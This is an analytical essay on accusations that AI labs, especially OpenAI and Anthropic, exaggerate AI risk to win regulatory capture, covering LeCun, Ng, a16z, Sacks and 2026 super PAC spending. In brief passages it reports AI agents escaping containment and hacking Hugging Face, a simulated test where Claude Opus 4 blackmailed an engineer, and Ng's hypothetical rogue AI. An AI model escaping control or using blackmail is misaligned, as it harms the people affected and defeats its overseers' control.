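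Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded that AI would "destroy us" unless the country made regulating it a priority "tomorrow". LeCun told Murphy that "people who want regulatory capture" were playing him, The Stack reported. He accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into supporting rules that would hurt open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

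In 2023 he had allowed that some executives believed their warnings. Now he was accusing a lab of spreading dubious evidence to get a rule. Some security professionals also disliked Anthropic's report. One consultant complained that it showed off what Claude could do without giving defenders a single "indicator of compromise", a technical trace that would help them recognize the attack. The complaint is fair if the report lacked such traces, but neither that omission nor self-promotion would make the report false. Anthropic could answer the doubts by letting outside investigators examine its records. Their findings would be better evidence of whether it exaggerated than anyone's opinion of the company.

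The incident was also an odd choice for a campaign against open models, because the attackers had used a closed one. Murphy's post called for regulation in general and didn't mention open models. Still, a lab that opposed open models could use the attack to make an argument that deserves an answer, even from someone who distrusts Anthropic. Anthropic could cut the attackers off, which the publisher of an open-weight model could not have done, and Hashim relayed the view that open-weight models would soon be capable of similar operations.

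### LeCun's own stake

When LeCun made his accusations, he worked for Meta, which had a great deal to lose from restrictions on open models. Meta had released its language model Llama for others to build on. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want Llama to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, as Android is for smartphones, and then earn money from additional services. Outside developers would help by building on Meta's standard.

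Meta also doesn't fit the usual picture of incumbents against entrants. LeCun spoke for open developers, many of them small, but Meta is one of the world's largest technology companies. The Decoder expected Meta's next model to match GPT-4, so a licensing threshold high enough to spare every start-up might still have covered Meta. Meta could easily have paid for the tests and paperwork, and it had more reason to fear a rule that made it responsible for what other people did with its published models.

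Companies on both sides of the argument were lobbying by then. In December 2023 an Associated Press article, published in The Star as *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed*, described technology leaders who called for regulation while working hard to turn the rules in their own favor. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in May, accused LeCun of doing this in Europe. Marcus's *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act* named LeCun among those pushing hardest to undermine the European Union's AI law after negotiators had apparently agreed on it. LeCun had claimed that negotiators added the rules for foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models, late in the process, and Marcus called this a massive misrepresentation. If the European rules served the public, a successful campaign to weaken them would have been the corrosive kind of capture that Carpenter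 and Moss describe.

But LeCun probably wasn't just repeating his employer's position. As The Decoder pointed out, a researcher of his standing could choose where to work, and he may have started Meta's open-source strategy himself. He had left Meta by January 2026, according to CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026), and he kept promoting open models afterward. With colleagues at the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI, he started Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world would jointly train a model without sharing their data. In Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun says he had tried to interest Meta's leadership in the idea, without much success.

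### Ng's interview

Ng made his accusation to the Australian Financial Review during a visit to Sydney in October 2023. He said some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He added that lobbyists had used this fear as "a weapon" to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community. Business Insider summarized him as saying that big technology companies were lying, but the word "lying" doesn't appear in the remarks it quotes.

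Ng made all three claims in these few sentences: that the companies wanted to avoid competition, that the laws would hurt open-source developers, and that the companies were creating fear to get the laws passed. He went further than LeCun on exaggeration by saying that the companies created the fear for a purpose. However, he named no company, and the published quotations contain no direct evidence, such as an internal document or lobbying record, of what any company intended.

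Ng's main target was licensing. In SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he describes licensing proposals as "massively, colossally dumb" and the product of "two bad ideas": that AI could make humans extinct, and that burdensome licensing requirements would make it safer. He said he supported "thoughtful regulation". Ng's phrase makes it easy to miss that the two ideas are separable. Someone could believe AI threatens extinction and think licensing a poor remedy, or dismiss extinction and still want licenses because of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

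### What evidence did Ng have?

Ng set out his reasons more fully that Halloween in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in his newsletter, The Batch. He had sought out people who worried about extinction and asked them how it might happen. He found their answers "frustratingly vague" and thought they amounted to saying that "it could happen". He accepted that many of these people were sincere, but argued that others had financial incentives: individuals could earn speaking fees, nonprofits could raise funds, and legislators could attract campaign contributions.

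Ng made a similar argument in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings with outside experts. He said that large companies had an interest in "hyping up fear" to obtain licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Such an interest is a reason for suspicion, but it falls short of the evidence of intention that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

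Ng also tried to estimate how likely extinction was. He imagined a scenario with three steps and gave each a probability over the next 100 years:

- a leading AI system goes rogue and pursues a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%);
- other leading AI systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1%);
- the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons (less than 1%).

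Multiplying the three gives a chance of 1 in 10 million. Ng wrote that, at that rate, one would expect this cause to produce an extinction about once in a billion years.

The method shows exactly where people disagree, but the result is extremely sensitive to the numbers. Someone who put the steps at 10%, 50% and 10% would get 1 in 200, which is 50,000 times higher than Ng's result. The second probability also has to assume that the first step has happened. If companies train their systems in similar ways, whatever made one system go rogue might have affected the others, making them less likely to stop it. Ng called his calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, and asked the government to fund more rigorous studies. Even a perfect estimate would show only whether the labs were wrong, not whether they were exaggerating on purpose.

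### The rules Ng wanted instead

Ng told the Senate to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, as IBM's Christina Montgomery had in May. He compared AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device or a machine for making a bioweapon, so he argued that governments should regulate the devices and weapons rather than license motors by horsepower. For the same reason, he criticized a recent White House executive order for judging a model's risk by how much computation went into it.

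This objection conflicts with the worry about new entrants. Small developers can't afford huge amounts of computation, so a computation threshold is the part of a licensing rule most likely to spare them. If regulators agreed with Ng that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, but still wanted licensing, they might require licenses for small models too.

To protect small companies, Ng instead proposed making the rules stricter as a product reached more people. A chatbot with 100 million users would face demanding requirements, while a research project with 100 users would face few. He also wanted large platforms to give government agencies, academics and journalists information about their effects. These proposals would burden incumbents more than start-ups, and they show that he didn't oppose all regulation.

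A rule based on the number of users works best for harms that grow with the size of the audience, such as disinformation. It works less well for a biological weapon, where one determined user might be enough. Ng doubted that AI made such weapons much easier to build, because the laboratory work would remain difficult, and he said most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree. He still supported studying in detail the steps needed to build one and making "reasonable regulations" to block them.

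### Replies from Hinton, Musk and Altman

Hinton, who had resigned from Google in May 2023, answered Ng on 31 October. He wrote that Ng was calling the idea of extinction by AI a "big-tech conspiracy", and countered, "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." His departure is good evidence that a leading expert could fear extinction without a company paying him to say so, which refutes the claim that the fear is purely a corporate invention.

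Ng had accused only some large companies of creating fear, and his newsletter accepted that many worried people were sincere. Hinton's resignation is evidence only about his own motives, and a company could still use his honest warnings for its own ends. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, made that version of the accusation in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). She described belief in existential risk as a "quasi-religious ideology" that large technology companies were using to promote their products and strengthen their position.

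Elon Musk responded instead to the claim about effects. He wrote that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", not from a start-up in a garage. If so, a government could regulate the clusters and leave the start-ups alone, which is roughly what Altman had proposed. Musk had his own interest, since he owned the AI company xAI.

At Cambridge University a few days after the interview, Altman said only that he respected Ng and "respectfully" disagreed, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Sam Altman debacle reflects a wider debate over AI safety*.

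### Ng's own stake and second thoughts

Ng had co-founded two online education companies, DeepLearning.AI and Coursera, and ran an investment firm, AI Fund. Fear of AI could directly hurt these businesses. In his Halloween newsletter, he wrote that high school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause extinction. The students were taking courses designed by Kira Learning, which Ng disclosed was part of AI Fund's portfolio. The same newsletter advertised a new course on building software with large language models, including OpenAI's.

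Ng's commercial interests don't all favor open source, since he also taught people to use a closed lab's products. He didn't ask Congress to exempt the businesses he invested in, either. Start-ups that sell AI for education or medicine make applications, which he wanted the government to regulate, though lightly while they had few users.

A year later Ng was more cautious about motives. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, he repeated that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors. He added that a frightening product can attract investors, because they may assume that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. But he also offered explanations for the warnings that don't require a plan. Someone who gets attention or praise for a mild warning may make a stronger one next time, and may then feel obliged to stay consistent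 with it.

Ng concluded that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", and said he preferred to judge policies by their likely effects, such as whether they would stifle open source. This was a better approach than the one he took in Sydney, where he told a newspaper why large companies were spreading fear, but he doesn't seem to have kept to it for long. According to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), a summary of a long interview, he argued again in August 2026 that a "handful" of large labs were exaggerating AI's risks to obtain regulation that would entrench their position.

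## What did Andreessen Horowitz and other investors add to the accusation?

Investors had been accusing the labs of seeking regulatory capture for months before LeCun and Ng did. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the accusation in June 2023, three weeks after Altman's Senate testimony. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and profit if those companies grow, so a rule that kept start-ups out of AI would cost them money. The investors added a theory of how regulation turns out in any industry, and they had enough money to campaign on it.

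### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, argues that AI will improve almost everything people care about and that a moral panic threatens to hold it back. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that he said he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. Andreessen uses Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to explain who benefits from the panic, but illustrates it with Prohibition instead of Yandle's example of Sunday closing laws.

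Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by start-ups and open-source developers. He doesn't name any of these executives.

Andreessen then reclassifies some of the Baptists as bootleggers. He first attributes the idea to "a cynic", but later says in his own voice that professional AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers are bootleggers because they are "paid to be doomers". This stretches Yandle's term, because a university researcher gains no protected market from an AI law. She might attract more funding if people are frightened, which is a reason to check her claims carefully. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's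 essay, followed one of its links about people paid to attack AI and reached a Stanford project that had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

The essay is also unclear about why some lab leaders warn of extinction. The passage on bootleggers suggests that executives want protection from competition, while a later passage on "Baptists who are actually building and funding AI" suggests that they want their work to seem important. These motives predict different behavior, since a vain executive might exaggerate the danger without wanting any law. Andreessen doesn't say how to tell which motive applies.

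### What Andreessen argues and what he asserts

Andreessen predicts that the bootleggers, who stand to profit from regulation, will win out over the Baptists, who sincerely believe it is needed. He argues that because the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers cynical, reform movements end with a cartel even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

Andreessen's evidence is one case, the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", he writes, but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. Peltzman's observation that the law's fixed costs drove out many smaller banks supports Andreessen's claim about the law's effect. But the growth of the big banks doesn't show that they shaped the law. Several had taken over failing rivals in 2008, before Congress acted, and Andreessen doesn't identify a provision that the big banks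 obtained. Bootleggers also don't always win. US airlines and trucking companies lost their protection from competition when Congress deregulated them.

Andreessen then claims that the same thing "is what is happening in the drive for AI regulation right now". He cites no bill and no meeting with officials. Even if he is right about banks, readers still need evidence that the same is true of AI.

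Andreessen acknowledges that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and he promises to consider their arguments on the merits. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, that it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also asks what observation could prove the fear of extinction wrong, which is a fair question for anyone who predicts a catastrophe. The argument about life is weaker, because a program can do serious damage that its makers didn't intend without being alive. In an incident that was nothing like an extinction, OpenAI said in 2026 that a swarm of its agents had escaped containment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

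The one danger Andreessen fully accepts is that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He would deal with it by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defense. He rejects any limit on open-source AI because he thinks only a totalitarian government monitoring every computer could stop it from spreading. That may be true of small models, but training the most capable models required very expensive computing clusters, as Altman had told the Senate, and a government could inspect those clusters without monitoring everyone's laptop.

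The essay ends with a plan that would also free the largest companies from restrictions. Andreessen calls them "jewels of modern capitalism" and wants them to build AI as fast as they can, provided that the government doesn't protect them from competition. He wants start-ups to have the same freedom and to receive no government assistance. A lab that simply wanted to avoid regulation would find little to complain about in this plan, although one that secretly wanted a cartel would dislike it.

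### Gurley's talk, "2,851 Miles"

In September 2023 Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, gave more historical examples in a talk at a Los Angeles conference linked to the *All-In* podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts. The talk's title referred to the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. According to *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023), Gurley quoted Stigler and had the audience shout, "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!"

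Gurley's best example came from his own experience at Benchmark, which had invested in Tropos Networks, whose wireless equipment could cover a city center with wi-fi. He said hundreds of mayors had hoped to offer the service free. When Philadelphia became interested, Verizon and Comcast sent lobbyists to the Pennsylvania legislature to push for bills protecting them, and similar rules spread to other states. If Gurley's account is right, this is close to what Stigler described. Gurley names the incumbents, the legislature they lobbied and the kind of competitor they wanted to stop.

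Gurley also discussed electronic health records and Covid antigen tests (Blank, 2023, *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*). According to TubeGraph's automated summary of the talk, he argued that the federal government offered doctors billions of dollars to buy health records software, but later rules required features that smaller suppliers lacked. He said this left them facing a "brick wall" and favored Epic Systems, a large supplier whose chief executive had sat on a federal advisory council. On this account, Epic could have gained without a rule naming it or banning a competitor, because the government decided which products it would pay for.

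Gurley picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so they show that incumbents can benefit from regulation and sometimes lobby to shape it, but not how often this happens. According to TubeGraph, he also cited a 1999 Morgan Stanley report, which concluded that major regulatory action tends to improve returns for an industry's largest companies. That finding is more useful than a few individual cases because it covers many industries. But a large company's returns might also rise under a rule that makes the public safer, such as one requiring tests of new medicines.

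Gurley said that AI incumbents were spreading "a negative open-source message" because they knew open source was their biggest threat. Mollman pairs this claim with a March 2023 interview in which OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever said that the company had been wrong to share its research openly and that releasing very powerful models would be "a bad idea". But Sutskever admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

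The remark is better evidence of a commercial motive than anything LeCun or Ng offered, because it is an admission by one of OpenAI's leaders. But it concerns OpenAI's decision to keep its technology secret, and many companies do that without asking the government to restrict anyone else. Gurley would need a similar admission about a law to fully support the claim about motive.

Gurley ended by saying that Silicon Valley had succeeded because it was so far from Washington. Blank, who teaches entrepreneurship, thought this was bad advice for start-ups entering a regulated market. Andreessen's firm soon decided to become more involved in Washington.

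### A theory that applies to every rule

LeCun's and Ng's case depended heavily on their low estimate of the danger, so someone who thought the danger was greater could dismiss much of what they said. Andreessen and Gurley argued that incumbents usually take control of new regulation. If that is right, a safety law might fail to protect the public even if AI is as dangerous as the labs say.

A theory that predicts capture everywhere can't distinguish a good rule from a bad one. It applies equally to Altman's licenses and to the rules that Ng designed to spare small companies. The investors also didn't apply the theory consistently. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (December 2023) praised the internet regulation of the 1990s as an example of good rules that helped an industry thrive. If some regulation turns out well, critics of a particular AI bill have to explain what is wrong with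 that bill.

### From "Little Tech" to Donald Trump

Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, used that post to announce that it would fund political candidates for the first time. It would support candidates of either party who favored an "optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose those who wanted to "choke off important technologies". He said start-ups needed a voice because the large technology companies were more interested in regulatory capture and preserving their monopolies. AI should obey the law, he wrote, but the government shouldn't regulate mathematics, research methods or the amount of computation that goes into a model. Tech Policy Press' *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* doubted that the announcement was very new, since Andreessen had been donating to politicians for years.

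In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) use "Little Tech" to mean start-ups, in contrast to the incumbents of Big Tech. They argue that every dominant company was once a start-up, and that after reaching the top it tries to "pull the rope ladder up" by obtaining laws that newcomers can't satisfy. They claim this has produced government-enforced monopolies or cartels in one market after another, and they also blame capture for rising prices in health care, education and housing. The firm cited the same concern for start-ups that summer when it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety.

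Some of the agenda's demands fit this theory, such as giving start-ups a fairer chance at military contracts. Others mainly suit investors. Andreessen and Horowitz object to a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains (increases in an asset's value before its owner sells it), saying it would "absolutely kill" start-ups and venture capital. They also complain that regulators stop big companies from buying start-ups. Such a purchase can make a venture fund a lot of money, but it removes a competitor and leaves the incumbent larger, which Joshua Gans feared licensing would encourage. Finally, they ask for a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies abroad, a year after Andreessen wrote that AI start-ups should receive no government assistance.

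Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, pointed out that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political action committees since Horowitz's announcement. Most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee. A firm can sincerely defend small companies while favoring those it has invested in, but the early donations are little evidence of its approach to AI.

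Later that month Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump for president. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024).

### What Andreessen said Biden's officials told him

In a December 2024 podcast interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, Andreessen gave a more dramatic reason for the endorsement. He said that he and Horowitz had met Biden administration officials that May. By his account, the officials told them not to fund AI start-ups, because the field would belong to two or three large companies that worked closely with the government and under its control.

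If officials did say this, it would be important evidence that the cartel Andreessen had predicted was a real plan, because officials have the power to create one. It wouldn't show that the labs had asked for one. A government might prefer to deal with a few companies because they are easier to supervise, an advantage Altman had mentioned to Senator Booker.

The story rests on Andreessen's memory of private conversations, and he told it after backing Biden's opponent. The administration's public position was different. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety tests but did not require a license. In July 2024 an agency of his Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models at that time, though it wanted the government to monitor their risks. These documents show that the plan Andreessen described had not become policy,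 but they don't refute his account, because officials might have been franker in private.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and other investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that the super PAC had $100 million and intended to defeat candidates who favored stricter regulation. Its early supporters included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale.

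The group wants light regulation and a single national AI law that would override state laws, a policy known as preemption. Some of its advertising doesn't mention AI. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a strategy, copied from the cryptocurrency industry, of talking about whatever matters to local voters, such as immigration or the economy.

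Published totals for the network's funds differ because they count different things. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million that year and had each given a total of $25 million by the 2026 elections. Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million, so these four people gave $75 million, a large share of everything the group raised. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run advertisements on political issues without disclosing its donors. In his 2023 talk, Gurley had called for the public to learn of a political donation "the minute a check lands".

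The group's most expensive fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. The group spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network that Anthropic helps to fund, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

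NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won in November. That success rate exaggerates the group's influence, because many of those candidates were running in safe seats. In one of the few close races it entered, two committees linked to the group spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The group had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. Stan also reports that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

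### The firm's own interests

Andreessen Horowitz manages more than $100 billion, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. In early 2026 its investments included Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, and LM Arena, which ranks AI models. Reuters reports that the firm has also invested in OpenAI, which would probably belong to the cartel the firm warned of.

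This gives the firm different interests from a typical start-up. If a licensing law moved profits from small companies to OpenAI, the firm would lose on some investments and gain on another. A law that slowed all AI companies equally could reduce the value of all its AI investments. One would therefore expect the firm to oppose safety rules in general, including those that fall mainly on the largest labs. Leading the Future's policy of light regulation for everyone is consistent with that.

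Jacobs complained in his notes that Andreessen questions other people's motives without considering how much richer he himself would become if AI succeeds. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that Andreessen is wrong about cartels.

A stronger reply is that the firm is itself seeking corrosive capture, which weakens or blocks rules, and several facts fit that description. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that the firm's founders contributed $116 million during the 2026 campaign, mainly to Republicans. In March Trump named Andreessen to his science and technology advisory council. But this accusation needs the same level of proof as the one against the labs. A critic would have to show that a particular rule would have served the public and that the firm's money or access helped to stop it. Engadget mentions favorable decisions by the Trump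 administration, including the end of a lawsuit against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, but acknowledges that donations alone can't explain them. Bores's defeat doesn't prove capture either, because the RAISE Act had already passed and his replacement on the ballot also supported AI safety.

### Brockman's donation

The investors argue that large labs want regulation and small companies suffer from it. Brockman's $25 million is hard to reconcile with this. He helps run the lab whose request for licenses started the argument, yet he was paying to elect opponents of strict rules alongside the people who had accused such labs of wanting a cartel. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* reports that he and his wife also gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC.

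OpenAI says the couple donated to Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Brockman has written that supporting AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". In September 2026, the couple dropped a plan to give another $25 million after the donation caused trouble inside OpenAI. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026) quotes an internal message in which Brockman wrote that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for its staff.

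We can't infer from one executive's donation what Altman wanted in 2023, and the two men may disagree. But the donation has led some critics to make almost the opposite accusation. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigns against Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because the public wants it, while funding a committee to defeat its supporters. Andreessen's bootleggers very much want the rules they ask for, but in this view the labs ask for rules they don't want at all.

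A large lab and a small one can also want the same law. A single national standard would spare both from following different rules in different states, and light requirements would save both money. Gurley's Tropos story is even an argument for preemption, since the incumbents in it won their protection from state legislatures. But if Congress overrides a state law that protects the public with something weaker, the main losers are the people the state law protected, and they may lose even if AI companies compete as hard as before.

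## How did Anthropic become the main target?

In 2023 critics aimed the accusation mainly at OpenAI, but by late 2025 they were aiming it mostly at Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. OpenAI had since backed away from licensing, and its president was paying to elect opponents of strict rules. Anthropic had endorsed a state safety law and later helped to fund a rival political network. This made Anthropic the obvious target for critics who believed that a lab wanted regulation for selfish reasons.

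### Sacks's accusations from the White House

David Sacks did more than anyone else to make Anthropic the main target of the accusation. Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became President Trump's AI and crypto "czar" in January 2025 and helped set policy on both technologies. He held this office when he criticized Anthropic in May and October 2025. He had sold some of his technology holdings but kept many others under White House ethics waivers. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the newspaper's suggestion that he was benefiting from his office.

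In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Sacks responded on the *All-In* podcast. According to Freedom Bunker, he said Anthropic had a pattern of seeking headlines with "the most sensationalist version" of a legitimate concern. He agreed that people should worry about job losses and uncontrollable superintelligence, but he thought Anthropic was exaggerating both risks far beyond the evidence and suspected it had "an agenda".

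Nobody could have had direct evidence in May 2025 about jobs that might disappear by 2030, though Sacks could fairly ask how Amodei had arrived at his number. To show that Amodei was deliberately exaggerating, Sacks would have needed some sign that Amodei privately expected a milder outcome.

In October Sacks accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work. In it, Clark recalled being afraid of shapes in his bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes. With AI, he wrote, people turn on the light and find real creatures, meaning powerful systems that their makers don't fully understand. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging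 start-ups.

Clark's essay is weak evidence of such a strategy, because in it he urged the public to demand more information from the labs and didn't ask for licenses. Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law signed two weeks before Sacks's post, was more relevant. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

Clark called the attack perplexing and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. In a longer statement on 21 October, Amodei said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had supported the California law because Congress hadn't passed one. He pointed out that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He said tens of thousands of start-ups used Claude, so harming them would make no sense for Anthropic.

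The exemption is a good answer to the effect claim, because sparing small firms can turn an incumbent's gain into a loss, as in the earlier example. SB 53's exemption is only partial, since a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must still publish a report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. But very few small companies could afford to train such a model in 2025.

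Amodei's point about customers is less convincing. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on Claude is Anthropic's customer, but one that trains its own model is a competitor. Anthropic could profit from a rule that stopped only the competing model.

Sacks can himself be suspected of opposing regulation out of self-interest, because the administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI, which would have suited many of the companies he had invested in. That doesn't make him wrong about Anthropic, and Yann LeCun made much the same accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack.

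### A "DMV for AI"

By the summer of 2026 Sacks was attacking a plan for a federal testing body. Amodei had complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that politics moved far too slowly for AI. In August Sacks said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind the idea of a "FINRA for AI". FINRA is a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

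Sacks called the proposed body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. He predicted that models would wait in line for testing, American companies would slow down "horribly", and China would win. He said the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

An approval queue that delayed every new model would also delay Anthropic's, so delay alone isn't capture. Incumbents would gain if their existing models stayed on sale while a newcomer waited for its first approval, or if they could prepare for the tests more cheaply. Sacks's prediction of capture therefore depends on details such as who must wait and how long a test takes.

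He also complained that the body wouldn't really be self-regulating, because it would report to the government. But AI companies could more easily control a body they ran themselves. Government backing creates a different danger, which Stigler described, that the industry could use the state's power to exclude competitors.

Sacks left the czar's post at some point before mid-September, when Townhall described him as Trump's "former AI czar".

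### The cartel charge

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the leading labs to slow down together and to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with employee-like access. He gave the example of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI. Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day.

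Sacks replied the following Friday, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to restrict output or raise prices, which American antitrust law forbids. Sacks added that if the labs insisted on their own regulatory framework, people would know they were making another bid for regulatory capture. Insisting on the framework is a poor test of that motive, because a lab that honestly believed in the framework would insist on it too.

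Erick Erickson, the conservative commentator who reported the reply in Townhall, found evidence for Sacks's charge in the essay itself. Amodei had written that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government mediated or enabled the labs' discussions, and Erickson inferred that Amodei knew the talks would otherwise be illegal. But a company might ask permission because it wants a cartel or because it wants to discuss safety without being sued. The scope of the permission would help to distinguish these motives. A waiver limited to dangerous capabilities would be less worrying than one that also covered prices or customers, and Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

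Erickson disclosed at the end of the column that Claude had written nearly all of it and had concluded that Anthropic was running a campaign for regulatory capture. Claude's conclusion isn't an admission by Anthropic, and a language model's conclusions depend heavily on the material and instructions it receives. The column gets at least one fact wrong. It says that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

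The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains more fully how labs could profit from a slowdown. Labs spend enormous sums on training because they fear that a competitor will overtake them, and an agreement to slow down would let them all spend less. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion on a new model to win customers from each other, and end up with the same market shares as before. If both had skipped the model, each would have saved $10 billion without raising prices. But a lab that feared the next model would be dangerous would want the same agreement, because it would lose customers if it stopped alone.

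The article also compares embedded evaluators to the published rates that nineteenth-century railroad cartels lobbied for so that members could catch anyone who secretly undercut the others. Evaluators could catch a lab that secretly trained ahead of schedule in the same way. But every agreement, including an arms-control treaty, needs a way to detect cheating, so the resemblance doesn't show what the labs' agreement would be for.

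A cartel also fails if outsiders can take its customers. Erickson himself wrote that open models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Hot Air, a conservative site, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 0.6 points behind OpenAI's best model on an index in November. If the American labs alone slowed down, their customers could soon switch to such models. The American Conservative suspects that Amodei's support for limits on chip exports, and for coordination with China, would deal with this competition. Hot Air thinks China would never cooperate and that the real aim is to push non-Western models out of the American market, but its own summary of Amodei's later proposals includes no ban on those models.

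Critics disagree about Anthropic's position in the race. Some think it is ahead and wants to keep its lead. Others, including an X user whose post Hot Air reprints, think it has fallen behind and wants competitors to wait. Either could be a motive for slowing down, but critics who would infer a selfish motive whether Anthropic was ahead or behind aren't really using its position as evidence.

### After the stock-market listing

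Anthropic went public that autumn at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in The Blaze, saw the listing as the culmination of a long campaign to spread fear and rig the rules. He noted that Anthropic had hired former Biden administration officials and pressed for limits on chip exports to China. He also accused it of hypocrisy for building the technology it warned about, and cited a simulated test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs.

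Anthropic had published that result itself. Wilcox treats it as a reason not to trust the company, while other critics say labs publish such results to frighten the public. Both responses discourage disclosure, since a lab would avoid criticism by keeping the test secret.

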